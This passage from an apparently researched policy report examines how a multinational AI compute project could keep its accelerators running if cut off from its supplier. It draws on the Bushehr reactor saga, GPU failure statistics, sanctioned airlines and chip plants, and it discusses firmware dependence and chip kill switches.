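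In July 1992, Iran's foreign minister was still urging Germany to finish the plant. On August 25, less than two weeks after the lawsuit was announced, Iran signed a nuclear construction agreement with Russia.

### A Russian reactor in a German building

The contract of January 8, 1995 gave Russia's atomic energy ministry $800 million and five years to complete the first unit with a VVER-1000, the standard large Soviet design. This is a pressurized water reactor like KWU's, but almost none of its dimensions are the same. In both designs, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, which boil a separate supply of water to drive a turbine.

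A VVER's steam generators lie on their sides and take up more room than KWU's, so FAS expected that the builders would have to enlarge the reactor building. The Russian design also did not match the German foundations, which cost Iran an extra $140 million. Iran made the job harder by insisting that the builder use the stored German equipment, which Iran had already paid for and thought would save money.

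Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, published the builder's own account in *Technologies of the East and the West combined at Bushehr NPP* (2015). Rosatom had good reason to make the task sound heroic, but the engineering details are specific and unflattering enough to be believable. Iran had looked after the equipment well but had no complete inventory, so Russian engineers had to unpack, examine and repack what they found in the storerooms. They could not trust the building plans either, because the Germans had changed many things during construction. Rather than wait for better information, the builder based its design on similar Russian equipment, then modified it repeatedly as engineers found the actual machines.

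Of the 80,000 pieces of German equipment, about 47,000 passed the Russian inspection. Another 11,000 seemed to work but had no specifications or manuals, and the Russians discarded the rest.

Emergency diesel generators are essential to safety because they supply power if the plant loses its outside connection. The German generators were already in place and in excellent condition, but in 2000 the builder rejected them because it could not qualify them for the required safety class without documents. It shipped in Russian ones instead.

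The builder also wanted to replace three large German cooling machines, which chill water for the plant's buildings and equipment. This time it looked for replacements abroad, including in South Korea, but every potential supplier refused because of the sanctions on Iran. The builder went back to the German machines and by 2008 had worked out how to qualify them without the missing documents. According to the manager in charge, it had spent eight years learning to do this.

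The turbine caused the worst problem. The German turbine hall was too short for a standard Russian machine, so the builder ordered a slower and shorter one from Turboatom, a Ukrainian company. Ukraine canceled the $45 million contract on March 6, 1998, during a visit by US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright. Rebuilding the foundation for a standard turbine would have destroyed the building. A Russian factory therefore made a shortened high-speed turbine, the only one of its kind. The engineers had no earlier machine from which to estimate how much it would vibrate, but it ran smoothly.

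In February 2011, with fuel already in the reactor, a reused German cooling pump about thirty years old broke and sent metal particles into the cooling system. The operators had to take the fuel out, and the resulting work lasted until April. The reactor started on May 8 and joined the grid on September 3.

### What the delay cost

By then Iran had waited 32 years since the Germans stopped work. The reasons changed over time.

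| Period | Main obstacle to finishing the first unit | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–1984 | The Iranian government did not want it | 5 |
| 1984–1988 | Iraq was bombing the site | 4 |
| 1988–1995 | No supplier was both willing and free to start | 7 |
| 1995–2011 | Converting the plant took far longer than planned | 16 |

The conversion took half the total time and more than three times as long as the contract allowed. Bad management caused some of the delay. Iranian firms fell behind on their part of the work, and in 1998 the Russian side took over the whole job on a turnkey basis. But the conversion would not have been needed if KWU had come back, so Germany's 1991 decision probably delayed the reactor by much more than the four years that passed before Iran signed with Russia.

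The cost is harder to establish. Vaez and Sadjadpour put it at almost $11 billion in 2012 dollars, among the highest for any reactor. Their method is odd because, according to a note, they converted the full German price of $4.3 billion, which they value elsewhere at nearly $21 billion in 2012 dollars. It would be better to add what Iran actually spent on the German phase, $9.6 billion by their conversion, to the roughly $2 billion for the Russian contract, which gives a similar total. For this money Iran got one 915-megawatt reactor instead of two 1,196-megawatt reactors.

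Rosatom concedes in its history that building a new plant would have been cheaper, and says the customer now agrees. Neither side knew this in 1995, when the half-finished plant looked like an asset and the German parts looked nearly new.

### Depending on Russia

Iran had replaced one foreign supplier with another, and the new one supplied the fuel as well. Russia agreed to provide it for ten years, for $300 million, and to take back the spent fuel. Iran has its own uranium enrichment plants, but it could not simply make fuel for Bushehr, Vaez and Sadjadpour explain. The design of the fuel assemblies belongs to the Russians, and infringing on it would end their safety and performance guarantees for the reactor. (Whether guarantees of supply from several countries would have helped is a question for the history of nuclear fuel guarantees.)

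The weakness of this position became clear in 2007. Under a September 2006 agreement, Russia was to deliver the first fuel in March 2007 and start the reactor that autumn, while Iran was to pay $25 million a month. According to World Nuclear News' *Iran's "unprecedented attitude" leads to Bushehr delays* (2007), Rosatom complained that Iran had withheld 60% of the money due in the last quarter of 2006, paid a fifth of what it owed in January and paid nothing in February. Talks on March 12 failed, and Russia put off the fuel delivery indefinitely.

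Iran denied paying late. It had switched its payments from dollars to euros, and it blamed the Russians for refusing euros unless the two sides amended the contract (World Nuclear News' *Financial problems contribute to Bushehr delays* (2007)). Its nuclear chief also complained that the Russian builder, Atomstroyexport, had changed its management eight times. Atomstroyexport said it had already lent Iran $140 million to keep construction going.

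Observers disagreed about whether the delay was really about money. The UN Security Council had imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, and US State Department spokesman Tom Casey took the delay as a sign of "Russia's own concerns about Iran's nuclear program", according to the Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2007). An Iranian official also accused Russia of delaying for political reasons. In *Behind Russia and Iran's Nuclear Reactor Dispute* (2007), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, gave more weight to commercial reasons. He wrote that the project had become much less profitable for Russia, but that Russia still wanted to finish it to prove that it could do so despite American pressure.

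The way the dispute ended fits both explanations. Iran agreed to compensate the builder for rising costs once the reactor was running, and the first fuel arrived in December 2007, nine months late. It also arrived two weeks after US intelligence agencies reported that Iran had stopped its weapons program in 2003, which made the delivery much less awkward for Russia. Both explanations are probably partly right. A payment dispute is a convenient reason for a supplier to give, and a customer that cannot go elsewhere may never find out why deliveries stopped.

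Bushehr also depends on Russian staff. Iran formally took over the first unit in 2013, but Russian specialists remained, and Rosatom is building two more reactors beside it. In November 2025 about 700 Russians worked at the site. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, Rosatom evacuated nearly all of them. Explosions near the plant had blown out some windows, according to World Nuclear News' *Construction of Bushehr nuclear power units 'remains a priority'*. By May only 20 Rosatom employees were left at the construction site, with four more in Tehran (World Nuclear News' *Rosatom continuing work for Iran's Bushehr units 2 and 3*).

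Rosatom's staff have been returning to Bushehr slowly. There were 25 on site in August (World Nuclear News, *Rosatom staff begin returning to Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant*, 2026) and 135 in October (Sputnik, *Rosatom Returns 135 Personnel to Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant in Iran*, 2026). In November, Rosatom planned to raise the number to 300 (Press TV, *Rosatom to increase personnel at Iran’s Bushehr nuclear plant to 300*, 2026). Its head, Alexei Likhachev, said in August that a full return would have to wait for a final agreement between the United States and Iran. Iran lost these staff even though Russia did not want to leave and had not cut off support for political reasons.

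Construction went on without most of them. By May, about 2,200 employees of Iranian contractors had returned and were working on the buildings for the new reactors. Iranian firms have learned to construct a nuclear plant's buildings, but its core equipment still comes from abroad. Factories in Russia are making the reactor vessel and steam generators for the second unit and will not begin shipping them until 2027.

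### How Akkuyu replaced its German parts

A project that loses a German supplier can find another in less than the sixteen years Bushehr waited. Rosatom is also building Turkey's first nuclear plant, at Akkuyu on the Mediterranean coast, with four reactors totaling 4,800 megawatts. In 2020 a Russian contractor ordered gas-insulated equipment to connect the plant to the Turkish grid from Siemens Energy, which had just separated from Siemens. Russia invaded Ukraine two years later, and the equipment did not arrive.

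Likhachev accused Siemens Energy of "demonstratively" refusing to hand over goods it had already made and been paid for (bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Rosatom plans legal action over non-delivery of Siemens Energy parts* (2025)). Siemens Energy told the broadcaster DW that it had waited a "long time" for permits from the German export control office, had since received them, and could still deliver "if the customer still wants" (DW's *Germany's Siemens Energy in legal spat with Russia's Rosatom* (2025)). But Turkey's energy minister had announced in September 2024 that Rosatom was ordering substitutes from China, and some had reached the site by the time the permits became public in January 2025.

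Germany delayed the license for longer than the builder could wait, and so never had to refuse it. The minister called the delay a political decision about goods that were under no sanctions. An exporter applying for an American license could face the same kind of delay, because the 90-day clock in that procedure can stop.

It is unclear how many months the missing German parts added to the delay. Likhachev spoke of extra expense and rescheduled installation. Turkey had wanted the first reactor to start in 2023, for the republic's centenary, and in January 2025 it still hoped to start it that year. But the plant was already well behind schedule when the parts failed to arrive, so they account for only part of the two-year delay.

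Akkuyu had three advantages over Bushehr. Grid equipment sits at the edge of a plant, so another manufacturer's product can replace it without a redesign of the reactor. The general contractor had designed the plant and knew what it needed, and a Chinese supplier was willing to sell. Iran had none of these advantages when it needed a turbine. The turbine had to fit an existing German hall, and Washington could persuade the government of the only company with a suitable machine to block the sale.

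### What carries over to chips

That last difficulty would be worse for a joint AI project. The United States had to persuade Ukraine not to sell a Ukrainian turbine, but it often would not need another country's agreement to block chip sales, because its foreign direct product rule already applies to foreign factories.

Bushehr also suggests that a project could win its case against a supplier and still be unable to proceed. The arbitrators awarded Iran equipment, but thousands of working pieces were useless without manuals. Accelerators depend on the manufacturer's firmware, drivers and unpublished repair information at least as heavily as a diesel generator does on its certificates. A contract that promises only hardware would leave the project in a similar position. The contract should also specify what happens if a member stops paying its share, since Iran's arrears gave KWU a respectable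 reason to leave.

A reactor that is 85% complete produces no electricity, whereas a data center with 85% of its accelerators can do roughly 85% of its work, as long as the missing items are not network switches or cooling equipment that everything else relies on. The project would also have less reason to repeat Iran's most expensive mistake, because it could put a second supplier's chips in a new hall and leave the old ones running. Moving the software from one chip design to another would still take substantial work.

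Delay would do more harm to an AI project, however, than it did to Bushehr. The reactor was still worth finishing because a reactor that starts thirty years late can run for decades. If newly sold AI computing power keeps doubling every nine months, it will grow roughly a hundredfold in five years, the *planned* length of the Russian conversion. A frontier AI project that stood still for that long would no longer be worth completing.

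Iran had held American diplomats hostage, fought a long war and given other governments good reason to suspect that it wanted a bomb. Germany, Canada or Japan would start from a much better position, with more allies and more willing suppliers, so the thirty-year delay should not be read as a forecast for them. The German refusal of 1991 is a better guide to their risk, because it did not depend on the customer defaulting or the manufacturer being hostile.

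## How long do installed machines keep running without spares and repair?

A data center that lost its supplier of parts would probably still have most of its accelerators working three years later. No one has published results from a large AI cluster run under those conditions, so this estimate rests on failure records from operators who could still get replacements. Most of those records count interruptions to computing jobs, which the chips usually survive.

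### Errors and dead chips

The most useful data comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 448 of Nvidia's A100 chips and 608 of its newer H100s. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) analyzed 895 days of logs for the A100s and 146 days for the H100s, a total of 11.7 million GPU-hours. They counted 16,642 errors after merging repeated messages about the same fault and excluding two error types that users' own programs usually cause. The operators replaced six chips in the same period.

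Four of the six were A100s that would no longer start up, or about 0.4% of the A100s a year. The other two were H100s with memory faults, or about 0.8% of the H100s a year. The H100 rate is especially rough because it is based on only two replacements in five months, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%.

Operators can clear most of the other errors by restarting a program, resetting the chip or rebooting the server. When an H100 finds a memory error that it cannot correct, it stops the affected program and marks the faulty row of memory. At the next reset, it replaces that row with one of its 512 spare rows, which nobody can replenish. Cui and colleagues counted 24 such errors on Delta's H100s. The replacement failed in eight cases, which they attribute to chips running out of spare rows.

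*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, reports that liquid cooling kept Delta's chips at around 40°C and that they were busy only about half the time. A frontier project would work its chips much harder. On one of the two Meta research clusters covered in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), operators swapped out GPUs about three times as often as on the other, possibly because of heavier workloads. Delta's H100s were also part of a combined processor, the GH200, which may fail differently from a standalone H100.

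Estimates of the share of failures that a restart can fix vary widely. *Leto* (2026) cites 22.7% for 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and 73% for a study of 256 GPUs. Not all of the remaining failures need spare parts, because *Leto* groups resets with repairs and replacements.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on a South Korean cluster of 504 B200s, which belong to the Blackwell generation that Leicht's coalition would buy. Nvidia's recommended fix, based on the error code, was a reset or reboot in eight cases and restarting the program in two. The other seven had no such code and included unreachable servers and unexplained slowdowns. An isolated operator could try a reset or reboot in all 17 cases, though it might have trouble diagnosing the last seven.

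### What Meta's training runs imply

Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on up to 16,384 H100s. The chips work in lockstep, so if one fails, the whole job may have to restart from its last saved copy. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and problems with the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 72.

If every one of those faults had killed a chip, the 148 faulty GPUs would be 0.9% of the total in 54 days, or about 6% a year. Adding the memory faults raises the annual rate to about 9%, and adding another 48 faults in smaller GPU categories, such as temperature sensors, raises it to 11%. These are upper estimates, since many of the chips would have worked again after a reset and a single bad chip can interrupt a run several times.

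Meta's newer figures are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) classifies 678 interruptions to a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. High-bandwidth memory accounted for 155 of them, and faulty GPU computation, previously the leading cause, for only 50. The paper does not state the period but gives a rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight GPUs, the job ran for about 74 days.

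On the same pessimistic assumption as before, computation and memory faults would then have killed about 3% of the chips a year. The figure rises to 5% if it includes all 122 faults in devices, some of them GPUs, on the servers' internal PCIe connections. Salpekar and colleagues credit the improvement partly to fixing specific faults and partly to aggressively removing malfunctioning GPUs. An operator without the manufacturer's help could still remove bad chips but would find fewer fixes.

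According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM encountered the most worrying hardware failure rates, 2–5% per month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures required repair by the vendor. These rates presumably count servers with any broken part. Without repairs, even 2% a month would leave fewer than half the servers working after three years. A technician could fix some of these faults with parts from other machines, but the rates suggest that the components around an accelerator may fail long before the accelerator does.

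Manufacturers also replace a lot of hardware at their own expense. Nvidia paid $894 million in warranty claims in 2025, up from $81 million in 2024, according to Warranty Week's *Discrete GPU Warranty Expenses* (2026). By the last quarter of 2025, claims had reached 0.9% of product sales. We cannot derive a failure rate for AI chips from these totals, because they cover all of Nvidia's products and part of the increase comes from higher sales and more expensive repairs. If a joint AI project were cut off, it would lose this service at a time when it also could not buy replacements elsewhere.

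### What happens to 100,000 chips

If a project starts with 100,000 chips and loses a fixed share *r* of those remaining each year, it has 100,000 × (1 − *r*)^*t* left after *t* years. The table applies this formula to the H100 rate on Delta, the two Llama 3 rates, and an intermediate rate of 2%.

| Chips lost per year | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
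| 0.8% (Delta's H100s) | 99,200 | 97,600 | 96,100 |
| 2% | 98,000 | 94,100 | 90,400 |
| 6% (Llama 3, without memory faults) | 94,000 | 83,100 | 73,400 |
| 9% (Llama 3, with memory faults) | 91,000 | 75,400 | 62,400 |

For chips that run hard but stay cool, a failure rate of about 2% seems the best guess, because it is above Delta's rate and below the pessimistic reading of Meta's recent data. The project would then lose about 6,000 chips in three years, while the computing power of newly sold chips would grow sixteenfold if it kept its current pace. The lack of new chips would therefore hurt the project much more than the lack of spare parts.

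Some commentators expect a faster decline, often citing a claim that busy AI chips last "three years at the most". In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces this claim to an anonymous interviewee quoted by an anonymous investor on social media. He contrasts it with a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired a server using the A100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020. Executives have their own reasons to say their equipment is durable, but this statement is still better evidence than the anonymous quotation.

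Microsoft's Natick project came close to the conditions of a cut-off. The company sealed servers in a capsule on the seabed for two years, where nobody could repair them. Fewer than 1% failed, about one eighth of the rate on land, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). Microsoft credits the capsule's nitrogen atmosphere and the absence of people bumping into equipment and pulling out the wrong cable. These were conventional servers, which run cooler than AI servers, but the result suggests that some faults in ordinary data centers come from maintenance itself.

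### Networks, optics, power and cooling

A training cluster also needs a fast network, and network faults are common enough to matter. *SHIFT* (2025) cites Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, which attributed 15.8% of its training failures to the network: 9.1% to network cards and 6.7% to optics. The optics are mainly transceivers, small plug-in devices that turn electrical signals into light and back, and they fail more often than copper cables.

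Only a small share of network parts fail, however. Each month at Alibaba, 0.057% of the links between servers and their rack's switch fail, and 0.051% of those switches have a critical error or crash, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Even if every fault were permanent, about 2% of the links and 2% of the switches would be lost over three years. A dead switch can cut off a whole rack, so Alibaba connects each server to two switches.

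Power and cooling parts rarely appear in records of training interruptions. Power supplies caused three of the 419 interruptions to Llama 3's training, and cooling caused two of the 678 in a later Meta job. They make up a larger share of repair records. In a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, the building or its environment accounted for 13% of repair tickets, other hardware for 41% and software for 46% (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*). One failed pump can also stop many racks at once.

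The project could often replace pumps, power supplies and optical transceivers, as Rosatom replaced the German grid equipment at Akkuyu, because companies in many countries make them. But only Nvidia makes the switches for NVLink, its fast connection between GPUs. If the project had 94,000 working accelerators but too few of those switches, it would have to leave some of the accelerators idle or run them in smaller groups.

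Spare parts cannot fix every hardware fault. In Meta's recent job, a firmware bug stopped solid-state drives from writing data, and a replacement drive with the same firmware could have failed the same way.

### Donor machines and spare pools

Cannibalizing means taking working parts from broken machines to repair others. It makes a large difference because a server usually holds eight accelerators and is awkward to use in a large training job if one of them has failed.

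At a 2% annual loss, about 94% of the chips still work after three years, but if the failures fall at random, only 62% of the 12,500 servers still have all eight chips. By moving chips between servers, technicians could raise the number of complete servers from about 7,700 to nearly 11,800. At a 6% annual loss, they could raise it from about 2,800 to 10,400.

In practice, failures cluster in particular machines, so more servers would remain complete than this calculation suggests. At the South Korean cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. Meta identified 40 chronically bad servers in its research clusters, between 1% and 2% of the total. Where it found the cause, the fault was in the GPU in only 28% of cases and in main memory in about 21%. Many of the servers with other faults would have had working GPUs that could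 be moved to other machines.

Newer designs make repair harder. The Meta study predicts that Nvidia's GB200 system, which links the GPUs in a whole rack, will change the unit of repair from a server to a rack. Technicians would also need to know how to swap the parts, and a replacement chip would have to work with the firmware of the parts around it.

Operators already keep some spare machines. Experienced cloud providers hold 2–6% of their servers in a spare pool, according to SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator*, and the South Korean cluster kept three of its 63. Such a pool normally covers for machines that are away for repair. In a cut-off, the machines with dead chips would not come back, and a 6% pool would last three years at an annual loss of 2%, one year at 6%, or eight months at 9%. (A reserve bought specifically against a cut-off could be much larger.)

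Better software can more than make up for the computing time lost to dead chips. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes and takes 10 minutes to restart, which leaves only 44% of the time for useful training. Their alternative divides the chips into groups and lets the healthy groups continue while one recovers, which reduces the stall to three minutes and raises useful training time to 80%. A project using the older method could switch to this one, lose a quarter of its chips, and still do more training than before.

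### When the same part fails everywhere

Everything so far assumes a steady failure rate, but the rate can rise sharply, as it did on Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran in the 2010s. Titan had 18,688 Nvidia GPUs and at first lost only about one a week. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, reports that failures began to rise in mid-2015, after more than two years of normal operation. At the peak, Titan was losing an average of 12 servers a day, each with one GPU, which would have amounted to almost a quarter of its GPUs in a year.

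Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* explains that Titan's GPU modules failed because silver sulfide corroded a resistor on their circuit boards. The chips themselves were fine. The operators could not easily repair the resistor and had to replace whole modules, which Nvidia had stopped making. Nvidia eventually found or manufactured enough for the laboratory to replace 9,500 by July 2017, about half of those in the machine.

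Using boards from other machines as spares would not have worked here, because every board of the same age had the same weak resistor. A joint AI project would face a similar risk if it bought one model of accelerator in one large order. The defect also took years to appear, so one like it could not have shown up in a 54-day training run or in Delta's five months of H100 data.

The laboratory found ways to keep using the GPUs that it could not replace. Zimmer and colleagues changed the scheduling software to assign the more reliable GPUs to the largest jobs and the less reliable ones to small jobs, where a failure would do less damage. In simulation, this gave large jobs 33% more hours on reliable GPUs.

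Heat greatly affected how long Titan's GPUs lasted. Cold air entered the cabinets from below, and GPUs near the top failed sooner. Goedecke reads the laboratory's survival curves as showing that more than 95% of the GPUs in the bottom section were still working after three years. After six years, between just over 60% and more than 90% of them were still working, depending on their position. An isolated operator could therefore make its machines last longer by running them cooler and less hard, but training would be slower.

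### Russian airlines since 2022

Other kinds of machines have actually lost their makers' support. In early March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying Russian airlines with parts, maintenance and technical advice. Western sanctions also prohibited other firms from selling the airlines parts. The airlines were flying about 980 passenger jets, more than half of them leased from foreign companies.

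Jets with the newest engines were among the hardest to keep flying. By October 2024, 34 of Russia's 66 Airbus A320neo-family jets were out of service, according to Russian press reports. Their engines need specialized overhauls that Russian workshops could not provide. Older models, with simpler engines and a larger supply of used parts, kept flying.

In June 2022 the Russian government advised airlines to strip some aircraft for parts so that the rest could fly at least through 2025. Reuters reported in August 2022 that Aeroflot, Russia's largest airline, was taking parts from an almost new Airbus A350. In 2023 Aeroflot sent an Airbus A330 to Iran, whose mechanics had decades of practice repairing Western aircraft under sanctions.

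These measures worked better than many people expected. Russian airlines carried about 112 million passengers in 2024, roughly as many as in 2021. But the fleet is wearing out, and in 2025 the head of Russia's aviation agency said airlines could retire about 230 foreign aircraft by 2030. Russian-made replacements have been repeatedly delayed.

However, the airlines were never fully cut off. Reuters found customs records for at least $1.2 billion in aircraft parts that reached them between May 2022 and June 2023, often through intermediaries in countries such as Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and China. A joint AI project run by Germany, Canada and Japan could hardly rely on smuggled parts, and its members' companies would risk US penalties if they tried. The project would probably do worse at keeping its machines running than the Russian airlines did with equally complicated ones.

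### The Afghan air force in 2021

The Afghan air force declined much faster. The US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction counted 211 aircraft in the air force's inventory at the end of June 2021, of which 167 were usable. US-funded foreign contractors did nearly all the maintenance on its American UH-60 Black Hawk helicopters, while Afghan mechanics could do most of the work on its older Russian-made Mi-17s.

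The contractors who maintained the Afghan air force's aircraft left with the American troops in the spring and summer of 2021. The share of Black Hawks ready to fly fell from 77% in April and May to 39% in June. Lack of maintenance was only part of the reason. The Taliban were advancing, and the air force was flying all its aircraft at least 25% beyond their recommended maintenance intervals. The heavy flying and the lack of maintenance made each other worse. American advisers had warned in January that without contractors none of the aircraft types would remain effective for more than a few months.

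The remaining contractors tried to coach Afghan mechanics by video call, and the Americans planned to overhaul some aircraft in other countries. Neither measure had time to help much before the government fell on August 15. Pilots flew dozens of aircraft to Uzbekistan and Tajikistan, and American troops disabled many of those left at Kabul airport. The Taliban have since repaired and flown some of the aircraft they captured, including a Black Hawk that crashed on a training flight in September 2022, killing three people.

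No data center is likely to face conditions like these, but the case is still useful. The helicopters stopped flying well before the air force could have worn them out, largely because the people who knew how to maintain them had gone home. Many data center operators rely on the manufacturer or server maker to diagnose difficult faults. If that help stopped, their broken machines could pile up within weeks, even if they had plenty of spare parts.

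### Chinese chip plants since October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring US citizens and residents to get a license before helping to make advanced chips in China. Within days, American equipment makers were withdrawing engineers from the Wuhan plant of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory. YMTC could then process roughly 100,000 silicon wafers a month. The Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. Chipmaking machines need frequent adjustment, cleaning and replacement parts.

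YMTC's expansion suffered first. The company could not install new American machines without the engineers, and it delayed a second plant and laid off staff, but its existing lines kept producing. In December 2022 the US government added YMTC to the Entity List, and the market research firm TrendForce warned that YMTC might have to leave the advanced flash memory market by 2024.

YMTC stayed in the market. State-backed investors put in about $7 billion, and the company turned to Chinese equipment makers for machines it could no longer buy from the United States. By 2025 it was selling memory chips with close to 300 layers, near the best in the industry, and its capacity had grown to an estimated 130,000 wafers a month. That September it set up a company to build a third plant in Wuhan.

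SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, also lost American support for its advanced production, yet in 2023 it made the processor for a Huawei phone that surprised many in Washington.

This cut-off was also incomplete, because Japanese and European suppliers could keep servicing many machines with non-American staff. China also already had an equipment industry that could expand to replace what was cut off. A joint AI project with Dutch, Japanese and South Korean members would have some comparable engineering advantages but no domestic maker of Nvidia-compatible parts.

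The three cases suggest that a project's own repair skills matter at least as much as the durability of its machines. YMTC's engineers had run their plant every day alongside the Americans and could take over much of the work, whereas the Afghan mechanics had never been responsible for most of the maintenance on a Black Hawk. A joint project can put itself in a position like YMTC's by requiring in its first support contract that its own technicians do the repairs while the manufacturer's are still there to correct them.

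## What is lost when firmware and software support stops, and can chips be switched off remotely?

Even a project that can repair all its own servers could not write new firmware for an Nvidia chip. If Nvidia stopped supplying software, the accelerators would keep running on the versions already installed, probably for years, but bugs and security holes would accumulate. There is no public evidence that Nvidia or the US government can switch off chips in a customer's own data center, but a later firmware update could add that ability, and the customer would find it hard to detect the change.

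### From boot code to training program

When a server starts, each accelerator first runs its boot code, a small program permanently built into the chip at the factory. The boot code loads the firmware stored beside the chip only if it has Nvidia's cryptographic signature. This firmware sets up the chip's memory, clocks and power. The driver then connects the chip to the server's operating system and loads more signed firmware. Programming libraries turn a researcher's code into operations that a particular chip can perform, and most of Nvidia's are part of a package called CUDA. Cluster management software assigns jobs to servers and monitors them for failures.

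None of these layers needs to contact Nvidia to run. Governments use Nvidia chips on classified networks with no internet connection, which is good evidence that an isolated project could keep operating too.

| Layer | Who can change it | Works offline? | Cost when updates stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot code | Nobody | Yes | None, as it never gets updates |
| Signed firmware | Nvidia | Yes | Faults and security holes stay; newer parts may not work |
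| Driver | Nvidia; anyone for the open part | Yes | New operating systems and chips may not work |
| Programming libraries | Nvidia for most of CUDA; anyone for open libraries | Yes | Newer research software stops fitting |
| Cluster management | Anyone for open tools such as Slurm | Yes | Small for open tools |
| Paid licensed software | Nvidia | Until the license runs out | Some features slow down or stop |

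Signed firmware is the layer a project could do least about. In 2014, Nvidia brought out graphics cards that required signed firmware for some functions. It did not release signed firmware that Nouveau, an open-source driver written by volunteers, could use to control the clock speed, so many of these cards stayed at their low startup speed. After ten years of skilled work by the volunteers, owners of newer cards got a solution in early 2024, but only because Nvidia had by then published firmware that an outside driver could load.

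An unfixed firmware bug can permanently disable hardware. In November 2019 Hewlett Packard Enterprise warned that some of its solid-state drives would fail permanently after 32,768 hours of operation, about three years and nine months, unless customers installed new firmware. Without it, drives that a customer had switched on at the same time would have failed at about the same time. For a project cut off from support, this would resemble the failures caused by corroded resistors on Titan, except that the fix would be a file of a few megabytes that the manufacturer was not allowed to send.

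A project without support would have to deal with security holes on its own. In September 2024 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets separate programs on a server share its GPUs. An attacker could have used the flaw to take over the whole server. Nvidia's first fix was incomplete, and Wiz found another serious flaw in the toolkit in July 2025. The toolkit is open source, so a project without support could have written its own patch, but it could not patch the firmware. Each firmware fix that Nvidia released to others would also put the project at greater risk, because attackers could study the fix to find the hole.

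Losing software compatibility would mostly mean more work for the project's engineers. Each official release of PyTorch, the open-source library in which researchers write most AI models, supports only a few recent versions of CUDA. A project stuck on an old CUDA version would have to keep using an old PyTorch release or adapt each new one itself. Its engineers would have the source code they need to adapt PyTorch, and because they would be training their own models, they could choose designs that suit the software they have. New hardware is a harder problem, because a spare accelerator from a later production run may need newer firmware or a newer driver than the project has.

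### Open and closed layers

Nvidia has published the source code of the part of its driver that runs inside the Linux operating system since 2022, and its Blackwell chips work only with this open version. That helps less than it might appear to, since much of the work of managing the chip happens in firmware that remains closed, as do important parts of CUDA. AMD publishes most of ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, so a project with AMD chips could maintain more of its own software. AMD's firmware, too, is closed and signed. (Rewriting a project's programs for a second maker's chips is a separate job.)

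Export law widens the difference between open and closed software. US export regulations generally do not cover source code published for anyone to copy, so an order to stop support would leave PyTorch, Slurm and the open part of the driver available for download. The order would apply to the firmware and closed libraries, which the project could not replace. A depositary holding the closed code and the signing keys could in theory make up for the lost support.

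### What the licenses allow

CUDA is free to download, but Nvidia can end its standard license if the customer breaks the terms or sues over the software, or if Nvidia decides to stop providing CUDA in a country. The customer must then stop using CUDA and destroy its copies. The copies would still work, though, and a German court might well hesitate to order a government laboratory to delete them. Universities and private contractors in the project would have more reason to worry, especially those with business in the United States.

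Other products enforce their licenses technically. Nvidia's virtual GPU software, which divides a chip among several users, needs a license from a license server. The customer can keep that server on its own premises, but the licenses on it can expire. Without a license, the software reduces performance in stages, starting after 20 minutes. A training cluster normally gives each job whole chips and doesn't need this software, though a project might adopt it without much thought to serve visiting researchers. Nvidia also sells a supported software bundle, AI Enterprise, at a list price of about $4,500 per GPU per year, or $450 million a year for 100,000 chips before discounts. That pays mostly for help and tested software, which a frontier developer would have to learn to do without in a cut-off anyway.

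### Kill switches, expiring licenses and location checks

People use "kill switch" loosely for several kinds of control that would affect a project very differently. Strictly, it means that someone outside can stop a working machine by sending a command. Makers of other equipment already have this power. In 2022 Russian troops took about $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine. When some of it reached Chechnya, the new owners found that someone had locked it remotely.

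A chip with an expiring license would stop working when the license lapsed, so the supplier state could shut it down by not renewing. In 2024 James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, published a design for chips that disable themselves unless they hold an up-to-date license from a regulator. He thought a firmware update could add this feature to existing chips within about a year, and that the H100 seemed to have the necessary security hardware. Nvidia is not known to have built anything like it. For a joint project, an expiring license would be worse than a kill switch, because disconnecting the data center from the internet would block a shutdown command but would not keep the license from lapsing.

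Refusing an update, by contrast, leaves the chip running as it was. Location verification reports where the chip is but does not stop it, so any consequences depend on what the recipient of the report does next. A failed location check could stop the chip if, for example, the manufacturer renewed the chip's license only after a successful check.

### China's questions and Nvidia's answer

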